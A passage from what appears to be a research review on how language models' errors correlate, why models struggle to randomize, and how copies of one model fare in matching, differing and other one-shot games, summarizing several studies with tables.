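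The models might have read about some of the outcomes during training. Spiro therefore set aside the questions that all three got right with near certainty, about 27% of the total. The mean correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78, so leaked answers don't explain the result.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of asking several models. If N forecasts have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the error of their average has a variance of (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single forecast. With independent errors, this would be 1/N. The N forecasts are therefore worth

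N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones, a number that statisticians call the effective sample size. With r = 0.77, three models are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. If two people each named a random probability between 0 and 1, ignoring the event and each other, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. Measuring how alike the models' judgments are would require correlating their forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't.

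Kim and colleagues' third data set has a similar weakness. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Each error is the model's rating minus a human's, so any quirk in the human rating shows up in every model's error.

### Many answers from one model

A model that answers the same question repeatedly gives a more direct view of how its instances relate to one another. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.51 million answers to 529 problems without seeing one another's answers. The error is measured in powers of ten, so an estimate of one million for a true value of 10,000 has an error of 2. Each error has three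 parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its extra bias on this question + what is particular to this answer.

Let A be the variance of the second part across questions and B the average variance of the third part within a question. Two answers to the same question by the same model share the second part, so across questions their errors have a correlation of A/(A + B). This correlation was 0.906 for the median model, compared with 0.591 for answers from two different models.

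The table applies the effective-sample-size formula to these figures and to the two smaller tests in the study.

| Problems | Correlation, same model | 30 answers are worth | Correlation, different models | 30 answers are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main set (529) | 0.906 | 1.10 | 0.591 | 1.65 |
| Science Olympiad (500) | 0.887 | 1.12 | 0.557 | 1.75 |
| Counting objects in containers (15) | 0.733 | 1.35 | 0.368 | 2.57 |

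More answers would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r however large N becomes. That limit is 1.10 for a single model on the main set and 1.69 for different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model cut its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been scattered around the truth on each question, averaging would have cut the error by at least 74%.

Yet the answers to any one question were almost independent. Suppose a model's estimates for some quantity are on average a hundred times too high. One instance's estimate may be above that average, but this doesn't make the next one any more likely to be above it or below it. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the correlation between these deviations within teams of instances and found values between −0.010 and +0.032. The instances err together because they have the same bias on the question.

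As in the market of Models P and Q, the answers are independent only for someone who already knows what is typical. Here, that means knowing the model's usual answer to the question.

The independence also depends on the instances having the same prompt. For some models, some runs used an older prompt and others used a revised one. When the researchers ignored this difference and measured deviations from each question's overall average, the correlation for one model, Qwen3-8B, rose to 0.65, because all members of a team had the same version of the prompt.

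*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found the same pattern with a different test. Ali had small models take exams up to a hundred times and checked whether they tended to get certain groups of questions right or wrong together on the same pass. In twelve runs where every answer had its own random seed, the test found no such groups. They appeared when all questions in a pass shared a seed, or when the same worked examples preceded every question. In the second case, one model copied the letters of the example answers. The test would probably miss a link among only a few questions, but both studies support using the product rule for separately sampled instances with a known policy and prompt.

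Errors on Fermi questions, like forecast errors, are calculated from a true value that is the same for every model. All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as anyone who tends to guess near the middle would, and this alone makes their errors correlate. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the correlation between two models' average errors on each question was still 0.60 to 0.69, so the models have more in common than this tendency.

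They also checked the answer key. On 29 problems, the models broadly agreed with one another and differed from the key by a factor of at least thirty. Four of these problems have answers that can be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Leaving out the 29 problems reduced the models' average shared error by only 5%.

### Open-ended answers

Many requests to language models have no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 such requests. They measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers to the same request by the same model averaged more than 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the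 average was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

A high score doesn't always mean that two answers contain the same idea. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined the data and compared answers that addressed the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Most of the rise from 0.1 to 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request. The shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither study compared the models' answers with people's, and people have likened time to a river since antiquity.

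For games, counting how often answers share an idea is more useful than an embedding score. Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% used a river. Two of these answers drawn at random would both use a river 72% of the time, even though the models came from three companies. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

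### Why models resemble one another

AI companies train their models on much of the same public text and use similar methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Some models also learn from text that other models wrote. Spiro and Jiang et al. both suggest causes of this kind for the similarity between models, but neither study tests them by changing one and keeping the rest fixed. The available evidence comes from comparing existing models.

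In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, other things being equal. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. These effects are small compared with the gap between the average agreement rate and the rate expected from random choice, so most of the similarity must have another source. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect. The average errors of models from the same family had a correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for models from different families.

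Architecture may matter less than one would expect. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching from the usual transformer design to Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse. They also found that similarity rose more strongly with capability among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that shared training methods contribute to the similarity.

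In Spiro's data, the models' average biases across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters from before the release of ChatGPT. Models may have picked up these biases from human text, though five data points can't establish much.

Even where families do differ, mixing them may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, both accept a false claim with probability

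p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The researchers tested fifteen models, in part with simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, choosing the second model from another family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier that share rose slightly. The formula shows why the gain is small. If each model errs on 20% of false claims, both would err on 4% by chance alone, and the lower correlation only reduces the total from 9.8% to 8.2%.

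### Hard questions and more capable models

Models can also err together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each model is then right half the time overall. From that accuracy alone, one would expect two unrelated models to be both right or both wrong on 50% of questions. The actual figure is 82%, even if the models answer each question independently.

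Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the Helm and Hugging Face data. Garg also co-wrote the earlier study. They fitted a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply for most pairs of models and became slightly negative for some.

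But difficulty is estimated from which questions the models fail. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost disappeared, because any question that these models tended to miss looked hard. It reappeared as they added models from other companies that could answer some of those questions. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the Hugging Face data, the models still formed clusters that matched their developers more closely than their strengths, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the agreement.

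The same problem affects the claim that more capable models are more alike. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on their errors 13.5 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the difference is 5 points. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their tests.

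Some of this rise could come from the tests. A better model makes fewer careless mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining errors falls on questions with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only where the key is wrong, and they would always give the same answer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder. It could still be one, because a mixture of easy and hard questions can produce excess agreement even when models are no more alike on the hard ones.

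The more accurate models in these collections shared more of their wrong answers. It is unresolved how much of this overlap goes beyond what would result from some questions being hard for all the models. Both studies date from early or mid-2025. Gorbett and colleagues cite a more recent finding by Kohli (2026) that nine frontier models serving as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A correlation of about 0.44 between every pair of judges would produce that figure.

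### From test scores to games

In a game that rewards matching, it doesn't matter why two players agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and have unrelated errors would have a κ of zero, yet they would win a matching game 81% of the time. They would lose about as often if the game rewarded different answers. So κ can't replace the plain agreement rate, because its corrections remove agreement that affects the players' payoffs.

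A correlation across many questions can't replace the agreement rate either. The 0.906 for Fermi problems means that two instances tend to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, not that they give the same answer 91% of the time. How often they agree in a single game depends on how the model spreads its choices on that one prompt.

Many games also have no right answer, so habits that count as noise in exam scores can decide the outcome. Ali found that a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" in 81% of its replies to four-option questions. If it chose A that often in the two-action coordination game, two instances would match 69% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the main pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, followed the letters rather than the content, though that pattern depended heavily on Llama-3.2-1B.

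These studies record only what models did, so none of them measures b, the probability that a partner would make the same switch as the player. But they suggest that an instance that can't predict how its model handles a question could reasonably treat its own answer as a clue to its copy's answer.

Test results may also carry over poorly to games because a game's prompt mentions other players. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a similar prompt, which told each model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Across the twelve topics, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, although fewer answers could be classified. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Many models moved from the obvious answer to the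 same few alternatives.

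## Whether language models can randomize

Game theory assumes that players can carry out mixed strategies and that they choose independently. These assumptions are connected for copies of one model, because if their shared policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, the copies will almost always choose that action, even when each samples separately.

### A game that calls for mixing

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested language models on asymmetric matching pennies, a game the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had earlier given to people. One player, Row, wants to match the other, Column, by playing Top against Left or Bottom against Right. Column wants to avoid a match. The payoffs below are multiples of a base prize, with Row's listed first.

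| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

No pair of fixed actions is stable, because one player always gains by switching. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. Column is willing to mix only if these are equal, so p = ½. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns 1 + (k − 1)q from Top and 2 − q from Bottom, which are equal when q = 1/k. Raising Row's highest payoff, k, therefore changes Column's equilibrium strategy but not Row's.

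Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 and tested six models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None is among the strongest current models, which may play differently. The models made each decision in a new conversation. The prompt described a one-time game against "another participant", labeled the actions with neutral letters and didn't mention randomization. Foster made twelve versions of every prompt by varying the letters, which action each letter stood for and which action came first in the list.

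With k = 8, models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row, and 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects also chose Top. Top is attractive because it earns an average of 4.5 against a Column player who chooses Left and Right equally often, while Bottom earns 1.5. But a Column player who expects Top will play Right, which makes Bottom better for Row.

Gemini's replies show that a model can predict its own copy badly. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize, and it never played Left when k was 4 or 8. The prompt didn't say that the opponent was a copy, but a Row instance facing a Column instance would usually have chosen the wrong action.

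With k = 2, the models hardly mixed and almost always chose whichever action came first in the list. Gemma did so in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen in 1,432. The other three did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Top came first in half the prompts, and that alone led the models to choose it in about half of their Row replies, which looked like perfect equilibrium play.

Foster read 28 replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all of them worked out the equilibrium correctly before arguing for a single action. One Gemma reply noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Such a choice lowers the model's payoff against an opponent who can predict it, but not against one who plays the equilibrium, since both actions then earn the same. Foster used half of the replies to each prompt to pick the opponent's best action and the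 other half to measure that action's payoff. The opponent earned 16% to 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model. Because copies share a policy, an opponent could learn these habits from one instance and use them against another.

### Carrying out a stated probability

A player can fail to mix because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't follow them. To isolate the second problem, Foster told the models, with no opponent involved, to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The nine probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%.

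When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter after reasoning. Told to choose J two times in three, for example, they chose J every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, while accurate randomizing would have produced about 166. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found the same behavior in an older model, GPT-4o. Told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B. Yet when asked to write down the probabilities, it was almost exactly right. Of five other models given the same 70–30 task, GPT-5.4 came closest, giving its most frequent answer in 77% of replies. The others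 gave theirs in 83% to 100%.

This difference affects how to interpret experiments on copies. Sinishaw and colleagues' players only had to state their probabilities, so they could mix much better than an agent that has to name one action.

Asking for randomness can make the choices of a model's instances more alike. In *Playing games with Large language models*, Vidler and Walsh (2025) had two instances of GPT-4o mini play single games of rock-paper-scissors. Random players would tie a third of the time, but the instances tied in 46% to 79% of games, depending on the prompt. Adding the word "randomly" to one prompt raised the share of rock from 75% to 90% and the share of ties from 55% to 79%.

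Models come closer to the required frequencies when they can see their own earlier choices, but their next choice then becomes predictable from those earlier ones. Foster's models made ten decisions in a row, with a record of the previous ones. When asked for even odds, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. When asked to choose one letter a third of the time, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas random choice would produce that count in about 12. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, saw similar alternation when older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models played 50 rounds of matching pennies. The larger models played each action about half the time, as the equilibrium requires, but in some runs one player won every round.

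### What training does to randomness

Much of this predictability comes from the training that turns a text predictor, called a base model, into an assistant. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Meta's 2024 Llama 3.1 base models with four assistants built from them. In one test, a model hid in one of seven places from an opponent that could read its probabilities and searched the most likely place. A model that chose each place with equal probability would escape 86% of the time. The larger base model, with 70 billion parameters, escaped 75.5% of the time, Meta's own assistant 31%, and the best of the other three assistants 53%.

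Jang and colleagues traced the change through the training of OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy after each stage. The average distance between the requested distribution and the model's answers rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. More training alone doesn't explain the rise, because a version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code had a distance of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the assistant version. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding single answers teaches a model to repeat its best one, but they didn't test this.

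Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated models' probabilities directly, rather than estimating them from samples, for prompts that ask for a random integer. In all fifteen pairs of small models, the assistant version spread its probability less evenly than its base model did. The favorite number also varied between models. For numbers from 1 to 30, with the start of the reply fixed, Gemma 3 4B put almost all its probability on 17 and Gemma 3 1B put 99.7% on 15. Two instances of the same model would therefore agree more than 99% of the time, while one instance of each would agree less than 1% of the time. Two players choosing evenly among the 30 numbers would agree 3.3% of the time.

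### Prompt details decide who matches

When a policy is nearly deterministic, differences between copies must come mostly from their inputs. In Foster's game with k = 2, two Row instances of Gemma with the same prompt always chose the same action. If one prompt had listed the actions in the opposite order, the two instances would always have chosen differently. They would not have reasoned about each other in either case. For an observer who knows only that the copies share a prompt, the order of the list correlates their choices, as the model's identity did in the market of Models P and Q.

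Listing order had less influence when the payoffs favored one action. With k = 8, most models chose Top wherever it appeared in the list. Models also don't always choose an action more often when it is listed first. When Vidler and Walsh moved paper to the front of the list, its share of choices fell from 25% to 13%.

The names of actions can matter as much as their order. When Nemotron, one of the models Foster tested, answered without reasoning, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often if the action was labeled Z rather than W. Meaningful words can have a stronger effect. Three of the models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning and the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". They no longer did so when the actions had neutral names.

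Copies of a model can make different choices even when given identical text. Ansari ran the same models on two machines that rounded numbers differently, and always took the most likely answer. The machines agreed in 117 of 125 cases. In the other eight, two numbers were nearly tied and rounding decided between them, so copies on different machines could differ every time.

A designer can use this sensitivity to make copies' answers more varied. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as a range of imagined people. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions between calls brought the overall results 21% closer to those of a real survey. Varying only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases barely changed the answers. The randomness here comes from whoever shuffles the prompts, not from the model.

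### Why temperature is not a mixed strategy

Raising the temperature usually makes copies act less alike, but it doesn't let a model choose its probabilities. A higher temperature only flattens the existing odds, so a model that favors the wrong action still favors it at any setting.

The temperature needed can also be higher than users can set. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o favored its preferred answer by odds of more than a million to one. Turning those odds into 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum was 2. High temperatures also make some replies unusable. At a temperature of 2, Gemma 4 gave invalid replies to 13% of Foster's game prompts.

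A mixed strategy also has to change with the game, as Column's does when k changes, but temperature adjusts randomness regardless of the payoffs. With k = 8, Column should play Left 12.5% of the time. Without reasoning, Gemma played Left 28% of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 32% at 1.5, so the extra randomness moved it further from equilibrium.

A reasoning model's answers can also vary when its reasoning includes no plan to randomize. When Gemma reasoned before answering as Column, it chose Left about 15% of the time, which is close to the equilibrium rate. In the replies that Foster read, Gemma justified Right by its larger equilibrium probability and Left on the grounds that it would raise the players' joint earnings. Sampling had in effect randomized which argument Gemma made, and that argument determined its choice.

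### Giving the model a random number

An external source of random numbers can let a model carry out a random strategy, but the model still has to decide to use it. Yang (2025) tested that decision in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* with five models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In the game, two players each had seven horses with different speeds and raced them one pair at a time, using each horse once. Both players choosing at random is an equilibrium, because every order of horses wins the same number of races on average against a random opponent. Before each race, the system offered the model a randomly chosen horse.

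The weaker models mostly ignored the offer. The stronger ones accepted it more often when the prompt included a hint that random choice was the equilibrium, especially against other strong models. They stopped randomizing against weaker opponents so they could exploit predictable play. Since the hint gave away the answer, accepting the offer shows that a model can follow advice, but not that it would have recognized the need to randomize.

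Foster gave models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it almost every time. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what perfect randomizing would produce in samples of that size.

The game results were mixed. With k = 8, Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision and chose Top 55% of the time as Row. Gemma used the tool in 98% of its decisions with k = 2 but only 7% with larger k, and still chose Top 99% of the time with k = 8. Nemotron usually drew a number but applied the wrong probabilities, playing Left 31% of the time as Column instead of 12.5%. Foster recommends giving the model both the probabilities and the tool when the right probabilities are known.

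The table shows how often two instances of a model with the same prompt and role chose the same action at k = 8.

| Model | Row, no tool | Row, with tool | Column, no tool | Column, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99% | 61% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 98% | 75% | 84% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 50% | 87% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90% | 52% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 52% | 66% | 74% |
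| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 66% | 100% | 99% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

The tool can make copies choose differently only if each receives its own number. In the task with stated probabilities, the models nearly always followed one rule, choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Two copies that used this rule with the same number would make the same choice.

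Accurate randomizing doesn't always make copies differ more, even when each copy gets its own random numbers. When Haiku played as Column, its instances chose the same move more often with the tool than without it, because the tool brought them closer to a strategy that plays Right seven times in eight.

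## One-shot games between copies: matching and differing

In Foster's game, one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ, so two copies can't both get what they want. In two other experiments, both players had the same aim. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to name something, such as a city, and rewarded either matching or different answers. Sinishaw and colleagues gave copies the payoff tables of seven types of game. In both experiments, the players chose once and could not communicate.

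### Focal points

Suppose two people each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If they chose at random, they would win once in a hundred tries. But people often settle on a few numbers, such as 1, 50 and 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called options that stand out in this way "focal points". *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) describes features that can make an option focal, such as being in the middle, at an extreme or the only one of its kind. An option may also stand out only to people who share a culture.

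Earlier experiments with people distinguished three ways players can match, and Ballestero and colleagues apply them to AI. A player can give the first answer that comes to mind, which may also be the first that comes to its partner's mind. It can give the answer it expects its partner to think of. Or it can look for an answer that stands out as the solution to the matching problem, as the Eiffel Tower does for two people who need to meet in Paris.

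In the first route, models agree without a reward and without thinking about their partner. Ballestero and colleagues call this primary monoculture, and they call the adjustments that models make in response to a reward strategic monoculture. They use a condition without a reward to separate the two.

*Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small test posted on an online forum, has no such baseline. Its author told five models from different companies to match one another's answers to 75 prompts, and pairs of models agreed 43% of the time. All five answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10. They might have given that answer without being told to match, since 7 was also the most common answer when Ballestero and colleagues asked models for a positive number and offered no reward for agreeing.

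### Twelve questions, with and without a reward

Ballestero and colleagues asked sixteen models and 301 people in the United States to name an athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a color, a disease, a flower, a food, a shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. In the picking arm, players could give any valid answer. In the coordination arm, they had to give the same answer as a partner, and in the divergence arm, they had to give a different one. People played with people and models with models.

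Each person took part in one arm and could earn a $1 bonus. The models received no money, but their prompts promised a "reward" for success. Each model answered every question 50 times per arm, each time in a separate conversation, for a total of 28,800 answers. The questions were open-ended, so there was no list of options whose order could influence the answers, as it did in Foster's game.

The table shows average agreement rates over the twelve questions. The last five rows are for two instances of the named model.

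| Pair | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Mixed-model pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Same-model pairs | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 28% | 40% | 12% |

In all three arms, each of the sixteen models agreed with itself more often than people agreed with one another. Models with high agreement in the picking arm also tended to have high agreement in the other two. Gemma 3 27B, the extreme case, behaved almost like a deterministic program. In 50 attempts at differing, it gave fewer than two different answers per question on average, while 50 people gave about 30.

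Most models adjusted in the right direction. The ten models trained to reason before answering were much better at differing. They agreed with themselves 17% of the time in the divergence arm, compared with 44% for the other six. Rates in the coordination arm were close, at 71% for the reasoning models and 76% for the others. All sixteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger current models may do better.

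The comparison with people needs care because a same-model pair is more like one person answering twice, with no memory of the first time, than like two people. Mixed-model pairs are more like two strangers, and their disadvantage at differing is only four percentage points.

The models' answers show strategic similarity. When asked for any positive number, models said 7 in 37% of replies, 42 in 33% and 1 in 6%. When matching was rewarded, 79% of replies were 1. Replies can also split between two focal points. When models were rewarded for matching on a letter of the alphabet, half of the replies were "e", the most common letter in English, and 46% were "a", so two replies drawn at random from all the models would match less than half the time. People sometimes used cues from outside the question. When matching was rewarded, the month they chose most often was November, at 36%, and the experiment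 took place on November 24.

The coordination and divergence prompts also included a request to think thoroughly, which the picking prompt lacked. When Ballestero and colleagues added that request to the picking arm, agreement fell from 58% to 45%. From this lower baseline, the reward for matching raised agreement by about 27 points instead of 14, and the reward for differing lowered it by about 18 instead of 31. The difference in prompts may also explain why Claude 4 Sonnet and two other models matched less often when rewarded for matching than in the picking arm, since the picking prompt encouraged quick, habitual answers.

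Models described the right strategy more often than they carried it out. Ballestero and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the models' written reasoning by strategy. The share that described looking for an obscure answer was 68 percentage points higher in the divergence arm than in the picking arm. Agreement fell by about half as much, and two copies that both look for an obscure answer can still choose the same one.

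Models don't always match answers better than people do. Aharon and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison used seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. When told only to pick an answer, the models agreed more than people did. When told to coordinate, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

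More reasoning did not help the models match. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two players who do this match only if they see the list in the same order. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above. Agreement also rose substantially when the models came from a single family.

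### Attempts to make copies differ

In the divergence arm, the models agreed on 27% of questions, far more often than players with a common policy must. When Ballestero and colleagues asked for lists of up to 100 valid answers, the models could usually fill them, except for the 26 letters and 12 months. Copies that drew evenly from lists of that length would agree on only about 2% of questions.

The researchers then showed each model its own list and asked it to choose one item at random. Two instances that both did this agreed 12% of the time, versus 26% for the same models in the ordinary divergence arm. Part of the remaining agreement comes from the weak randomization described in the previous section, since the models still favored some items on their lists.

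Agreement fell further, to 4%, when one instance chose from a list and the other answered the ordinary divergence prompt. The two copies now had different inputs, so their distributions could differ, but somebody had to decide which copy would get which prompt. For mixed-model pairs, choosing from lists lowered agreement from 8% to 3%.

In the ten models whose settings allowed the test, the lowest temperature raised a model's agreement with itself in all three arms and the highest lowered it, as theory predicts. Raising the temperature to help copies differ therefore makes it harder for them to match. Even at the extreme temperatures, people remained better than models at differing and worse at matching.

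The researchers also told each instance to answer as one of 50 people from the human sample, described by age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. These personas brought same-model agreement closer to the human rates, but the models still agreed significantly more often than people when they were supposed to differ. In mixed-model pairs, personas didn't help the models differ and made them worse at matching. Personas give copies different inputs, much as using two models does, but copies with different personas may still give the same answer.

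### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

In the main experiment, Ballestero and colleagues described the partner as "another LLM". In one variation, they described it as a person using "an identical copy of you", which ought to help the model choose. An instance that has to match its copy can pick the answer it would give most often, without guessing at another model's habits. An instance that has to differ from its copy should randomize as evenly as it can, because the copy is likely to make the same clever choice.

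The information helped slightly in both arms. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the game rewarded matching and fell by 2.0 points when it rewarded differing. The improvement at differing was larger for models that don't reason before answering. Describing the partner as "another person" changed the rates even less, by 0.9 points when the game rewarded matching and by 1.2 points, in the wrong direction, when it rewarded differing.

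The information changed the models' written reasoning more than their answers, which agreed almost as often as before. In the divergence arm, the models wrote 36% more sentences of reasoning when the partner was a copy, and they discussed randomization more often. In the coordination arm, more of them looked for an answer that stood out as a solution, and fewer tried to guess what would come to the partner's mind.

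### Seven types of game against a copy

Sinishaw and colleagues told every player that its counterpart ran the same model. They tested two models that run on their companies' servers, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The two-player games had two to ten actions. Each instance saw the payoffs, had the goal of maximizing its own reward, and stated a probability for each action. The study covered about 53,000 plays, including those in a set of team games.

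Their score puts different games on one scale. Let a be the two players' combined payoff, O the highest combined payoff in the table and W the lowest. N is the combined payoff in a symmetric equilibrium, and if there are several, it is the lowest of them. The score is

(a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N, and

(a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N.

A pair therefore scores 1 for the best possible outcome, 0 for this equilibrium and −1 for the worst possible outcome.

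The seven types were the five games from the opening section, plus a public-goods game and the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to match but prefer different actions. Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna and the open-weight models.

| Game | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0.86 to 1.00 | best ones close to the hosted models |
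| Stag hunt | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Public goods | 0.47 to 0.60 | 0.7 to 0.9 for Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.47 to 0.60 | mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.47 to 0.60 | mixed, with −0.88 for Gemma 4 e4B |
| Chicken | 0.86 to 1.00 | −0.21 to 0.76, mostly near 0 |
| Anti-coordination | 0.86 to 1.00 | several below −0.5 |

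The type of game mattered, but the number of actions made little difference. Among the open-weight models, larger ones did not consistently do better. Gemma 3 12B was among the best at the stag hunt and the public-goods game and among the worst at anti-coordination. If two copies each put all their probability on one action, their anti-coordination score is the rate at which they differ minus the rate at which they match, so a score of −0.5 means they chose the same action three times out of four.

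### What a score above zero shows

The paper's title is about whether language models beat Nash, but a positive score means only that a pair did better than the worst symmetric equilibrium. In the coordination game with two actions, both players toss a coin in that equilibrium. Two copies that always choose A score 1, although always choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium. Sinishaw and colleagues illustrate their idea with a Battle of the Sexes in which both players choose A, which is also an equilibrium, and get 3 and 2 instead of the 1.2 each they would get by randomizing.

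The prisoner's dilemma is a stricter test, because its only equilibrium is mutual defection. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who each cooperate with probability p score p, so GPT-5.6 Luna's score would correspond to cooperating about half the time.

Scores above and below zero are also measured in different units. With the earlier payoffs for chicken, drivers who never go straight score 1. Drivers who go straight a quarter of the time crash once in sixteen encounters and lose six times as much as in equilibrium. They still score only −0.05, because the worst outcome is far worse. This may be one reason so many of the open-weight models' scores in chicken are close to zero.

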